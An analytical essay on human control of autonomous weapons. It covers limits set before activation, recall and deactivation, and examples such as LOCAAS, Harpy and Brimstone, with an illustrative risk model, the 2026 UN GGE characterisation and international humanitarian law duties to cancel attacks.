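# Human control of autonomous weapons after activation: limits set in advance, the ability to stop, and the effect on adversaries

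## What it means to activate a weapon that cannot be called back

An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it, or switched it on. Some stay in one place, as sea mines do, and others fly over an area and search it. So far armed forces have used them mostly against missiles, aircraft and other plainly military objects, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects machine learning to change that, because it will let weapons recognise more kinds of objects, and armed forces will then use them in more kinds of places.

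People can control an autonomous weapon both before and after activation. Before activation, they can limit the area it covers, the time it runs, the kinds of object it may attack and the number of attacks. Use within such limits is called bounded deployment. After activation, they may still be able to recall or deactivate the weapon. Recalling it means ordering it to break off and return, divert or wait, while deactivating it means ending its ability to attack. Many weapons cannot be recalled or deactivated once they are activated.

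Weapons of this sort are older than the computer. Landmines attack without anyone picking the victim, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) notes that the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon include them. Homing weapons came with the Second World War. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, starts the American history with "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of 1943 that steered by the sound of a U-boat, and the Bat, a glide bomb of 1945 that homed on ships by radar. A person picked the target for both of these, but not for CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, detected passing submarines by sonar and then released a homing torpedo. Anti-radar missiles, which home on the emissions of an air-defence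 radar, are also decades old, and a few anti-radar weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, can circle until a radar comes on.

### From planning to the end of the mission

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, is a useful example of the stages of using an autonomous weapon. The United States developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then drove off to hide.

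Suppose a military staff believes that launchers are hidden in a certain area. When planning the attack, its officers consider what else is there, such as villages, roads and their own troops, and then set limits for the weapon. LOCAAS, for example, could fly out 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles, and its software held a library of target signatures. A set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, like one of these signatures, is called a target profile. Once activated, the weapon flies to the box and searches it, and its software compares each object the sensors detect with the library. The weapon attacks an object only if it matches, and this single use of force against one target is called an engagement. The mission ends when the weapon explodes or, at the latest, when it runs out of fuel.

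How much a person can do along the way depends almost entirely on whether there is a link to the weapon.

| Stage | What people can do without a link | What a working link adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Study the area; choose another weapon or none | Nothing |
| Setting limits | Fix area, time, target profile and number of attacks | The option of changing the limits later |
| Activation | Go ahead or hold back, for the last time | A decision that people can still reverse |
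| Search | Nothing | Redirect the weapon, shrink the area, recall it |
| Target selection | Nothing | Approve or reject the object |
| Engagement | Nothing | Abort, if the seconds allow |
| End of mission | Nothing; fuel, a timer or a built-in device ends it | Order a return or deactivation |

Target selection is the task where human and machine shares are hardest to separate. In military doctrine, as Sari explains, selection is a long process in which staffs start with a large pool of candidates and eliminate more and more of them. With a weapon like LOCAAS, people have done most of this narrowing before launch, from everything in the theatre to "missile launchers in this box". The software then selects one particular vehicle from that category. The common phrase that a machine "chooses the target" is therefore only half true, although the software's final selection determines who dies and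 no human makes it.

LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. Work connects this concern with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires a weapon that cannot finish its engagements in the time its commander intended to break off or get an operator's input before continuing. A data link would have allowed LOCAAS to get that input, but it would also have raised the price and given an enemy something to attack.

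### Approval, supervision, or neither

Military writers describe human involvement by its place in a "loop" of decisions. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of autonomous weapons, gives the three standard terms. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the decision, for instance by approving each attack. A human "on the loop" can override the weapon throughout, but the weapon attacks without human input; this is called a supervised weapon. A weapon is "off the loop" when nobody can guide or override it after launch.

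The Patriot air-defence system and the Aegis system on US warships can work under human supervision. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for a crew to handle, and the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. With the CAPTOR mine, no one could intervene once it had armed.

These are closer to three conditions that one weapon can be in than to three types of weapon. For example, a drone with target-recognition software may need its operator to approve every attack by radio. If an enemy jams the radio, the drone follows its lost-link rule, the instruction that covers a break in contact. If the rule is to fly home without attacking, there will be no attack without approval. If the rule is to carry on and attack whatever fits the target profile, the drone goes from human approval to no human involvement as soon as it loses the signal.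 Whoever wrote the rule, perhaps months earlier, made that decision for the operator, and the enemy determined when it took effect by jamming the radio.

A supervised weapon can also become impossible to call back, so a promise of human supervision is about as reliable as the weapon's radio link and its rule for what to do if that link is lost. This fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes supervised weapons.

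A link to a human operator would be pointless for some weapons. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small submunitions, or "skeets", over a group of vehicles, and each skeet finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. Work calculates that human approval would require 40 operators, one per skeet, and warns that a general duty to supervise could push commanders back to cruder, unguided bombs. This argument is convincing for skeets, but it does not apply to a weapon that searches for half an hour, because a person then has time to learn something and act on it.

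### Why a bullet raises a smaller problem

Nobody can call back a bullet, an artillery shell or a "fire-and-forget" missile, which homes in on the shooter's chosen target without further help. These weapons raise few of the worries that autonomous weapons do, because the shooter chose the target and the target has little time to change. A rifle bullet covers 400 metres in roughly half a second, and a person walking moves less than a metre in that time.

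The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, stretched both conditions. A ship's crew fired it towards a target at an estimated distance. If the missile detected nothing at that distance, it began a radar search of the whole area that the target could have reached at full speed since launch. That area grows with the square of the flight time. A target moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles after half an hour, and in a circle four times as large after an hour. The missile might detect a different ship in that area before the one the crew intended to hit.

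With LOCAAS, nobody would have had a particular missile launcher in mind as the target. Work explains that a person using what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. Someone who launches a searching weapon knows the category of target, the search area and the latest possible time of attack. But that person does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where, and so cannot know who will be near it.

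Wood doubts that this makes a difference in kind. Anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery all work without control at the moment of impact, and few people consider them inherently wrong. Wood holds that greater distance in space or time calls for more precautions but does not by itself destroy control. This seems right about time, since half a second and half an hour differ only in degree. The choice of object is harder to treat as a matter of degree. Precautions can make it likely that everything in the box that looks like a launcher is one, but even then no one has chosen a particular launcher to strike.

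Still, a weapon can leave much about its attack undecided at activation without being dangerous. CAPTOR left the hour of attack entirely open, but Work rates its risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. The risk rises when anything other than the weapon's intended targets can enter the area.

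### The September 2026 characterisation

Governments have found it hard to put these differences into words. They are trying to do so in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The GGE adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who spoke at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed it.

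Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Before the adoption, In den Bosch put a reading of the paragraph on record, which is preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. Under this reading, the test is what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals that relied on purpose or main function but had not adopted them. An anti-tank weapon therefore qualifies if its attack can kill the crew.

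The Chair also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase in one sub-paragraph, means a grouping that the people behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the system determines the objects within a category, the weapon remains within the characterisation. By implication, skeets over a tank column that an officer has identified fall outside it, and a LOCAAS looking for any launcher in its box falls inside. The Chair proposed adding the word "specific", and Nigeria's delegate supported the proposal, as another United Nations transcript shows. Without that word, a state could have argued that "all tanks in this district" is also a group of targets, and most searching weapons might have fallen outside the characterisation.

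In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari objects to other words, "operating together" and "capable". Earlier drafts, including the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari takes that to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery did not count, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. All three may be different in the next attack, so nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance. "Capable" broadens the text further, since a sensor might count merely because it could supply data for such an attack. States might then have to give that sensor the same legal review as a weapon.

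In den Bosch answered that the new words mean the same as the old ones and avoid terms that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this, but does not call the breadth a flaw in itself. The doubt matters in practice because, if the weapon's parts change from one attack to the next, it becomes unclear which human act was the activation.

Lundgren and Wood call the wording far too broad. A system built only to destroy equipment can still kill, for example when debris from its target falls on a town, and the Chair deliberately reads the wording to include such systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), instead called the version in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The breadth does little harm while the paragraph is only descriptive, which is how Türkiye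 said it understood the text when it agreed to join the consensus. It will matter more once duties depend on the description.

The main sentence of paragraph 25 is little help on the question of stopping a weapon, because it sets a test of capability that a weapon can meet with a dependable recall link or with no link at all.

### Control before use and control during use

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared US policy on weapons with US policy on driverless cars and found that "human control" covers two things. Direct control means that a person can step in, for example to override the machine. Indirect control is justified trust in how the machine will perform, which people build through design and testing. The Pentagon's directive mainly concerns indirect control. The exception is its rule that a weapon must break off an attack or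 seek input from its operator if it cannot finish as intended, and a weapon without a communications link can only break off.

Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over each individual attack. Wood calls this a ban in disguise, since it would also outlaw anti-missile defences that few people object to, and argues that limits set beforehand are enough. Wood gives the example of a thermostat that someone sets in the morning and cannot adjust for the rest of the day. The room turns out too cold for a colleague who is due to visit and gets ill in the cold. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat the whole time but forgot about the colleague. In the same way, a commander who chooses the place, the hours and the target profile controls the weapon and is responsible for choosing badly.

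This explains who is responsible, but the visit in the example was already in the diary. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, care in the morning would not have helped, but a dial within reach would have. Control before use depends on what a person can foresee, and control during use lets that person respond to what they learn later. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and that the software does not keep learning in the field.

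A good set of limits can be worth at least as much as a human with a button. A US delegation told the GGE that an operator who presses "approve" by reflex exercises little or no judgment, even if the control looks complete on paper. Without a button, control depends entirely on the forecast people make before launch, which becomes less reliable as the area grows, the search gets longer and the target profile broadens.

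## Limits set before launch: time, area, targets and number of attacks

The four usual limits on an autonomous weapon cover time, area, type of target and number of attacks. A commander can decide, for example, that a weapon should search one valley for half an hour, but the decision has no effect until somebody sets a timer, enters coordinates or restricts the fuel. Each limit depends on a different part of the weapon and fails in a different way, and a strict limit of one kind does not always make up for a loose limit of another.

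### Time and area

Time is the easiest limit to enforce, because a flying weapon has to stop searching when its fuel or battery runs out, even if everything else on it fails. A timer can end the search earlier, which matters when the weapon could stay up for much longer than its commander wants. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable flying weapons that can wait over an area before they attack. In a post for the ICRC's law blog, Bode and Watts report that the types manufacturers offer for use against people can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours.

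A time limit is meant to keep the attack close to the moment when somebody last checked the area. It does this imperfectly, because the timer starts at launch and the officers' information may be older. If their latest pictures are three hours old at activation, a half-hour search ends three and a half hours after anyone looked. The situation can also change within minutes. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, gives the example of a house that enemy soldiers are using. When they leave, the house stops being a lawful target, but it looks the same to a sensor and the timer may have twenty minutes left.

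Officers limit the area by drawing a boundary on a map and storing its coordinates in the weapon. The onboard computer then keeps comparing the weapon's calculated position with the boundary. It therefore enforces the limit on the calculated position, which can differ from the real one.

Many flying weapons get their position from satellites. If jamming blocks the signal, a weapon may fall back on inertial navigation, which measures the weapon's accelerations and uses them to calculate how far it has moved. Small errors in this calculation add up during the flight. A false satellite signal is worse, because it can make the calculated position wrong without any warning. Suppose a weapon is set to search a square of 5 by 5 kilometres, and a false signal shifts its calculated position 1 kilometre to one side. A fifth of the ground it searches then lies outside the square, in a strip that nobody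 checked for villages.

Planners can guard against this by checking a margin around the box. Designers can make the weapon stop searching when it can no longer determine its position reliably. The software has to check the target's position as well as the weapon's, because a sensor inside the boundary can detect things well outside it.

### Target profiles and the number of attacks

Engineers write the target profiles, and the crew may be able to choose which of them the weapon uses. The sensor and software enforce this limit by rejecting whatever does not match. The limit fails when something else produces the same readings as a target. For example, the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns on warships fire automatically at incoming missiles. They recognise a missile by checking whether features such as its speed and angle of approach fall between minimum and maximum values that the operators set.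 Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) that these guns also destroy friendly targets that fall within those values.

When civilian objects far outnumber targets, even a low error rate can make a large share of the software's matches wrong. For example, a district might contain 200 civilian trucks and two missile launchers. If the software inspects them all, accepts both launchers and wrongly accepts one truck in a hundred, it will accept about two trucks, so about half of its matches will be wrong. Tests on a range without trucks would not show these errors.

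The software can also identify an object correctly when the object is not a lawful target at that moment. Boulanin and colleagues think a user can sometimes trust the target profile for the whole mission if it captures only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. They contrast these with a bridge, which is a military objective only in certain circumstances, such as when an army needs it to bring up supplies. The bridge looks the same after the army stops using it.

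Ammunition limits the number of attacks. A weapon that is itself the warhead can attack only once, and neither jamming nor a software error can change that. A gun with a full magazine, or an aircraft that carries many small munitions, needs a software counter to cap its attacks. The cap limits the damage a mistake can do but does not affect which object the weapon attacks. It also applies to each weapon separately, so a crew that launches twelve single-use missiles has authorised up to twelve attacks.

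### The Harpy

The Israeli Harpy, a weapon against air-defence radars that Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled in the early 1990s, has simple limits. *Loitering Munitions* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2017) lists an endurance of two hours, a range of 400 kilometres and a warhead of 32 kilograms. The crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect radars. It flies a search pattern there and, when its sensor picks up a signal that fits the target profile, dives into the source and explodes.

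A Harpy's fuel limits how long it can fly but hardly limits the area it can reach. A circle with a radius of 400 kilometres covers about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain, so the limit on area has to come almost entirely from the programmed search pattern. A more distant search area also leaves less time to search. If 400 kilometres is the farthest a Harpy can fly on its fuel, then it travels at about 200 kilometres an hour, and a search area 200 kilometres away leaves it one hour to search.

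Its target profile is good by the standard of Boulanin and colleagues, because an air-defence radar is military by nature and few civilian objects emit similar signals. But the signal carries no information about the radar's surroundings. A radar next to a clinic transmits the same way as one on an empty hill, though 32 kilograms of explosive will have very different effects at the two sites.

If the Harpy finds no radar, it must still come down, and loitering munitions are not built to be recovered. Gettinger and Holland Michel do not record whether a built-in device destroys it first. If it has no such device, or the device fails, it lands with a live warhead in a place that nobody chose.

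It is uncertain how far armed forces have relied on these limits. Experts widely treat the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, but Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has used it autonomously in the field. A later version, the Harpy NG, can fly for nine hours, so if only fuel limits the search time, it can search more than four times as long as the earlier version.

### Brimstone and its search area

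The original British Brimstone missile let aircrew set the limits for each attack in much more detail. Britain wanted it for fast jets to destroy Soviet tank columns from a safe distance, but it entered service only in 2005. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, lists the data for an attack, including the target's position, the points where the missile starts and stops searching, the point at which it self-destructs and the mode of attack.

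The War Zone's *Brimstone Precision-Guided Missiles Are Headed To Ukraine Within Weeks* describes how inertial navigation takes the missile towards the target area after launch, before it starts to search. The crew can set the missile to begin searching only after it has passed a given point, which Army Technology connects with low collateral damage. The missile could then fly over friendly troops or a village without treating anything there as a target. At the start point, its radar starts sweeping the ground ahead and to both sides, and the software classifies the objects that return an echo. If one matches, the missile tracks and hits it. If the missile reaches the stop point without a match, it ends the search and destroys itself further on.

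The crew sets the number of attacks by choosing how many Brimstone missiles to fire. Against a column, the crew can fire three or six, and each attacks a different vehicle according to the vehicle's place in the line. Against vehicles spread over an area, the crew can fire three to twelve, with different search areas. Brimstone flies faster than sound and had a range of about 12 kilometres according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* (2012), so its flight time limits the attack to roughly half a minute.

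Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in RAF trials in 2005. But several accounts state that rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot, then kept the missile out of use. FlightGlobal wrote in 2011 that the missile's radar seeker had been "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for conflicts at the time. Business Insider reports that the rules in Afghanistan required a human operator to guide missiles, to avoid hitting civilians by accident.

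According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of insurgents on the missile's radar. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile that arms RAF Typhoons* reports that the software could tell a tank from a truck. But the insurgents drove trucks, so a target profile that suited a war against Soviet armour could not separate fighters from civilians in Afghanistan. The half-minute flight and small search area did not solve this problem.

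In 2007 Britain ordered a second seeker for the Brimstone missile, one that follows a laser's reflection. A person keeps the laser on the chosen vehicle and can watch it until impact. Think Defence estimates that development cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile, and that converting each missile cost £35,000 to £45,000. It says the change was also made because the RAF wanted a small, precise weapon to use against buildings and other unarmoured targets. The manufacturer, MBDA, still offers both methods. Its data sheet, *Brimstone* (2017), advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and a fire-and-forget mode.

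CSIS, a Washington think tank, states that the RAF used the original Brimstone in Afghanistan and Iraq, which appears to contradict this history. But the British defence ministry's statement *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) says that crews in Afghanistan and Libya had until then fired Brimstones one at a time with laser guidance. The original had no laser seeker, so those missiles must have been converted. The ministry's account is more credible because it comes from the operator and was written at the time.

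The same statement shows that the rules were never a permanent ban. On 15 September 2011, two Tornado jets fired a salvo of radar-guided missiles at a large group of armoured vehicles that NATO had found near Sebha in southern Libya. Think Defence counts 22 missiles and calls this the first combat use of the radar-guided version. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The ministry thought the missiles had probably destroyed or damaged more, and CSIS notes that nobody reported collateral damage.

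The reports are right about Afghanistan, but "unusable" is too strong. The RAF accepted the missile's method of finding targets again once the targets were massed armour, which fitted the missile's profile. Sebha is weak evidence about accuracy because nobody has published an account of where all 22 missiles went. It is better evidence of how a military judged the limits, a judgment that depended far more on the scene than on the missile.

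### How the risk grows with area and time

A simple model shows how much each limit contributes. Let r be the number of civilian objects matching the target profile that appear per square kilometre per hour. Over an area A and a time T, the average number of appearances is rAT. To get the chance of at least one, divide the area and the time into a great many small pieces, each with the same tiny chance of an appearance. The chance that every piece stays empty comes to exp(−rAT), where exp means a power of the number 2.718. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore:

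1 − exp(−rAT)

For illustration, suppose r is 0.002, or one such object per 500 square kilometres each hour, and the search area is 25 square kilometres. Over half an hour, rAT is 0.025 and the chance of at least one appearance is about 2.5%. Over six hours, rAT is 0.3 and the chance is about 26%. Doubling the area has the same effect as doubling the time, and either roughly doubles the chance when rAT is small.

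The age of the information also affects the risk. If civilian vehicles stay in the area once they have arrived, the relevant time runs from the last check. With three-hour-old pictures, the half-hour search carries a 16% chance instead of 2.5%. This may be the easiest risk to reduce, since checking the area again just before launch requires no change to the weapon.

The weapon may not attack every such object that appears, because it may fail to detect the object or a further check in its software may reject it. Suppose that it attacks one in five. Multiplying rAT by this error rate of 0.2 gives the expected number of wrongful attacks, which is 0.005 for the half-hour mission and 0.06 for the six-hour one. The table converts these into attacks per 1,000 missions and adds a cap of one attack per mission. It assumes that no real targets are present.

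| Illustrative mission over 25 km² | Chance that any civilian vehicle appears | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 missions, no cap | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 missions, cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, vehicles arrive singly | 2.5% | 5 | 5 |
| Six hours, vehicles arrive singly | 26% | 60 | 58 |
| Six hours, vehicles arrive in columns of 30 | 1% | 60 | 10 |

When vehicles arrive one at a time, the cap makes hardly any difference, because a second mistake on the same mission would be rare. The cap helps more when real targets are present. If the weapon would find and attack a real launcher every two hours on average, it will usually have used its one attack before it comes across a civilian vehicle, and the figure for the six-hour mission falls from 58 to about 19. A weapon with a cap of one is therefore most dangerous to civilians when the intelligence was wrong and the box holds no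 targets.

The formula assumes that objects appear independently of one another and at a steady rate. Vehicles in a refugee column do not appear independently. In the table's last row, the average number of vehicles is unchanged, but they arrive 30 at a time, so the chance of any civilian vehicle appearing drops to about 1%. When a column does arrive, a weapon without a cap would attack six of its vehicles on average. The cap prevents five of those six attacks, so it helps most when vehicles arrive in groups, which the formula does not account for.

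The rate is unlikely to stay steady either, because people flee when fighting starts, which is also when armed forces launch weapons. If r is ten times higher than usual during one of the six hours, the chance of at least one appearance rises from 26% to 53%. Mistakes can also come in clusters, because twelve missiles with the same software will probably all misjudge the same kind of bus.

The formula also leaves out everything already in the area at launch. Those objects may be the smaller part of the risk for a Harpy, but they are nearly all of it for Brimstone. At the illustrative rate, a new civilian vehicle would enter the 25 square kilometres during Brimstone's flight about once in 2,000 launches. In Afghanistan, the danger came from the buses and trucks that were already on the road when the crew fired.

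### Where limits can replace a supervisor

A limit set before launch rests on a forecast, so it can replace a supervisor only if conditions at the time of the attack still resemble those the planners expected. Boulanin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the law, which requires those who plan an attack to be able to foresee its effects. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat. In their view, users would also have to restrict the environment in which it operates and supervise it in all but the most static and predictable settings.

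A busy place can still be predictable. Traffic on a motorway may be very regular, so a planner who knows the pattern can foresee that a weapon searching for trucks will find civilian ones, and decide not to launch it. It is harder to plan for places that can be quiet at noon and full of people at two o'clock. Even if the planner is careful and all the limits work as intended, the weapon can still attack the wrong people there.

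Forces can make a place more predictable, for example by fencing off an area or excluding civilians while the weapon is active. In the model, this lowers r. A ban on civilians works only while people know about it and have somewhere else to go. Estimating r is also difficult. Schraagen warns more generally that wars destroy the stable conditions on which AI systems depend, and traffic counts from before a war may be a poor guide to traffic during it.

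The main objection to relying on prior limits is that an area small enough for people to foresee what will happen in it may be too small to be useful. LOCAAS, for example, was meant to hunt mobile missile launchers. A circle of 25 square kilometres has a radius of 2.8 kilometres, so a launcher driving away from its centre at 30 kilometres an hour leaves it within six minutes. As with the Tomahawk's moving ship, the area to search keeps growing, and after half an hour it is about 700 square kilometres. Searching all of that for another half hour raises the illustrative chance of a civilian vehicle appearing from 2.5% to 51%. Roads and hills would shrink the real search area, but probably not to near 25 square kilometres.

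Ten weapons could cover the same area in a tenth of the time, which would cut the expected number of new arrivals by nine tenths. But the cap on attacks would rise from one to ten, which would put any refugee column in the area in much greater danger.

Some experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted expect better technology to solve the problem, because more capable weapons would need less user control during an attack. Better recognition would lower the error rate, and it might have let the original Brimstone tell a bus from a pickup. It would not help with the bridge or the house, where the object stays the same and only its use changes. A sensor could sometimes detect signs of the new use, but often the information exists only in a report that reaches headquarters after launch.

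The objection is therefore strong for moving targets among civilians and much weaker for warships on the open sea or massed tanks in a desert. Manufacturers are moving towards the harder cases. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined, 14 have target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say that a human operator must approve each attack by these weapons. If armed forces replaced that approval with limits set before launch, they would be doing so where forecasts are least reliable.

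## The decision to activate: legal duties and responsibility

An operator who approves each attack can judge the target and its surroundings just before the weapon strikes. If limits set before launch replace that approval, somebody has to make the same judgements at activation, before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit. For example, an officer who fires a guided missile at a radar asks who is near that radar now, while one who activates a weapon to hunt radars for six hours has to ask who might be near any radar it could find during the search.

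International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, leaves these judgements to people. The fullest argument about what it requires at activation is the ICRC's October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A December 2025 version adds a summary and small edits but keeps the reasoning. The ICRC's central demand is that commanders assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period, and allow for all "reasonably foreseeable" changes after activation. The United States disagrees with the ICRC on much else, but it also holds, in its GGE working paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), that the duties bind combatants and not machines.

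According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), states disagree about how much of the judgement the law requires people may write into software. Some treat this as a technical question and hold that nobody needs to supervise a program that reliably carries out the assessment its user intends. Others hold that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a value judgement that only a person may make. Both camps expect the user to foresee, before activating the weapon, whether it could have unlawful effects.

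### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty on these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC wants users to make sure that any object that triggers the weapon will still meet both conditions when it is struck. A military radar normally will, but an object that is a military objective only because of how it is being used, like the bridge in the earlier example, may not.

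People are harder still to target lawfully. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, gains legal protection at that moment, but a sensor may not detect the change. Even a white flag can be ambiguous, as the ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat it as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

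The United States is more permissive about attacks on unknown targets. In its view, an officer who lays anti-tank mines across a mountain pass with no particular tank in mind can still respect distinction by intending to hit military objectives and using a weapon that reliably selects them. The ICRC accepts some uses of this kind, but it would call an activation indiscriminate if the officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, or did not know what besides tanks could trigger it.

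Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Lawyers judge this forecast on what the attacker could know at the time. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the deaths of patients who lose their treatment when a clinic loses power. The advantage can change over time. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage before an air raid but much less once the aircraft are home. If the raid ends three hours into a six-hour search, the weapon can keep searching for three more hours for targets that no longer justify the same risk to civilians.

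An attacker must take precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. These include checking that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and warning people where circumstances allow. Most of these duties require only what is "feasible". When Britain joined the treaty, it defined that word as what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, International Review of the Red Cross, 1998).

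The United States lists monitoring and self-destruction among the precautions that commanders should consider. The ICRC adds that such features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, and that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take one. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use a slower one instead, provided it would achieve the same aim and leave time to intervene.

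### Whether the duty to cancel requires a way to stop

One precaution, in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, is that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would probably be excessive. The rule does not specify who must cancel the attack and sets no standard for the weapon, so lawyers can read it in two ways. On a broad reading, a force can comply only if it is able to stop its weapons. On a narrow reading, people must use whatever means of stopping they have, and a crew with none breaks no duty by failing to stop the weapon.

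The ICRC leans towards the broad reading. It argues that the duty continues throughout the attack, so instructions given in advance are never enough on their own. Attackers must also keep collecting information during the attack as far as they can. The ICRC concludes that designers need to build autonomous weapons so that users can monitor events and deactivate the weapon in time.

But the ICRC makes an exception for weapons that people cannot deactivate. These must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that ends autonomous operation once the weapon no longer serves its purpose. So even the ICRC does not treat every weapon without a recall link as unlawful. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

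Britain gave the clearest statement of the narrow reading in 1998, when it declared that Article 57(2)(b) binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. A crew that has launched a weapon without a communications link can do neither. Algeria similarly tied "everything feasible" in Article 57 to the "means available at the time", in a declaration reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Neither declaration mentions autonomous weapons or addresses a state that itself removes the possibility of cancelling or suspending an attack by buying weapons without links.

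The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the rule in Article 57(2)(b) binds it only so far as the rule is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The ICRC holds that it is, but words the customary rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel an attack, so the dispute over what is feasible arises here too. In 2024 the United States said that international humanitarian law already provides the prohibitions and regulations for these weapons.

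Boulanin and colleagues report a practical objection that the broad reading could make fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, although armed forces have long used them. Some states also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting moves at machine speed. The missile objection is a good reason to reject a universal duty to build in a recall link, but, like Work's argument about skeets, it is much weaker for weapons that conduct long searches.

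The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the rule concerns what people do when something becomes apparent. Even under that reading, Article 57 separately requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm, so a commander with two suitable weapons may have to choose the one that can be recalled. The two readings differ most when a force has no suitable weapon that it can stop. The narrow reading does not require the force to acquire one, but under the ICRC's reading the lack of a stopping device is a design fault.

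### What counts as one attack

Most of these duties apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not set when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle, but for a weapon that may strike several objects over six hours, it affects how long the duty to cancel lasts and how much harm and advantage an officer may weigh against each other.

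Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be at activation or only once the weapon has selected its target. The other is to identify the human act that sets off the attack. A treaty on landmines supports the second approach, since it bans the indiscriminate "placement" of a mine, however long afterwards the mine might explode. For an autonomous weapon, the nearest equivalent to placement is activation. A possible exception is a weapon that someone activates far from the search area and that starts searching only when it arrives.

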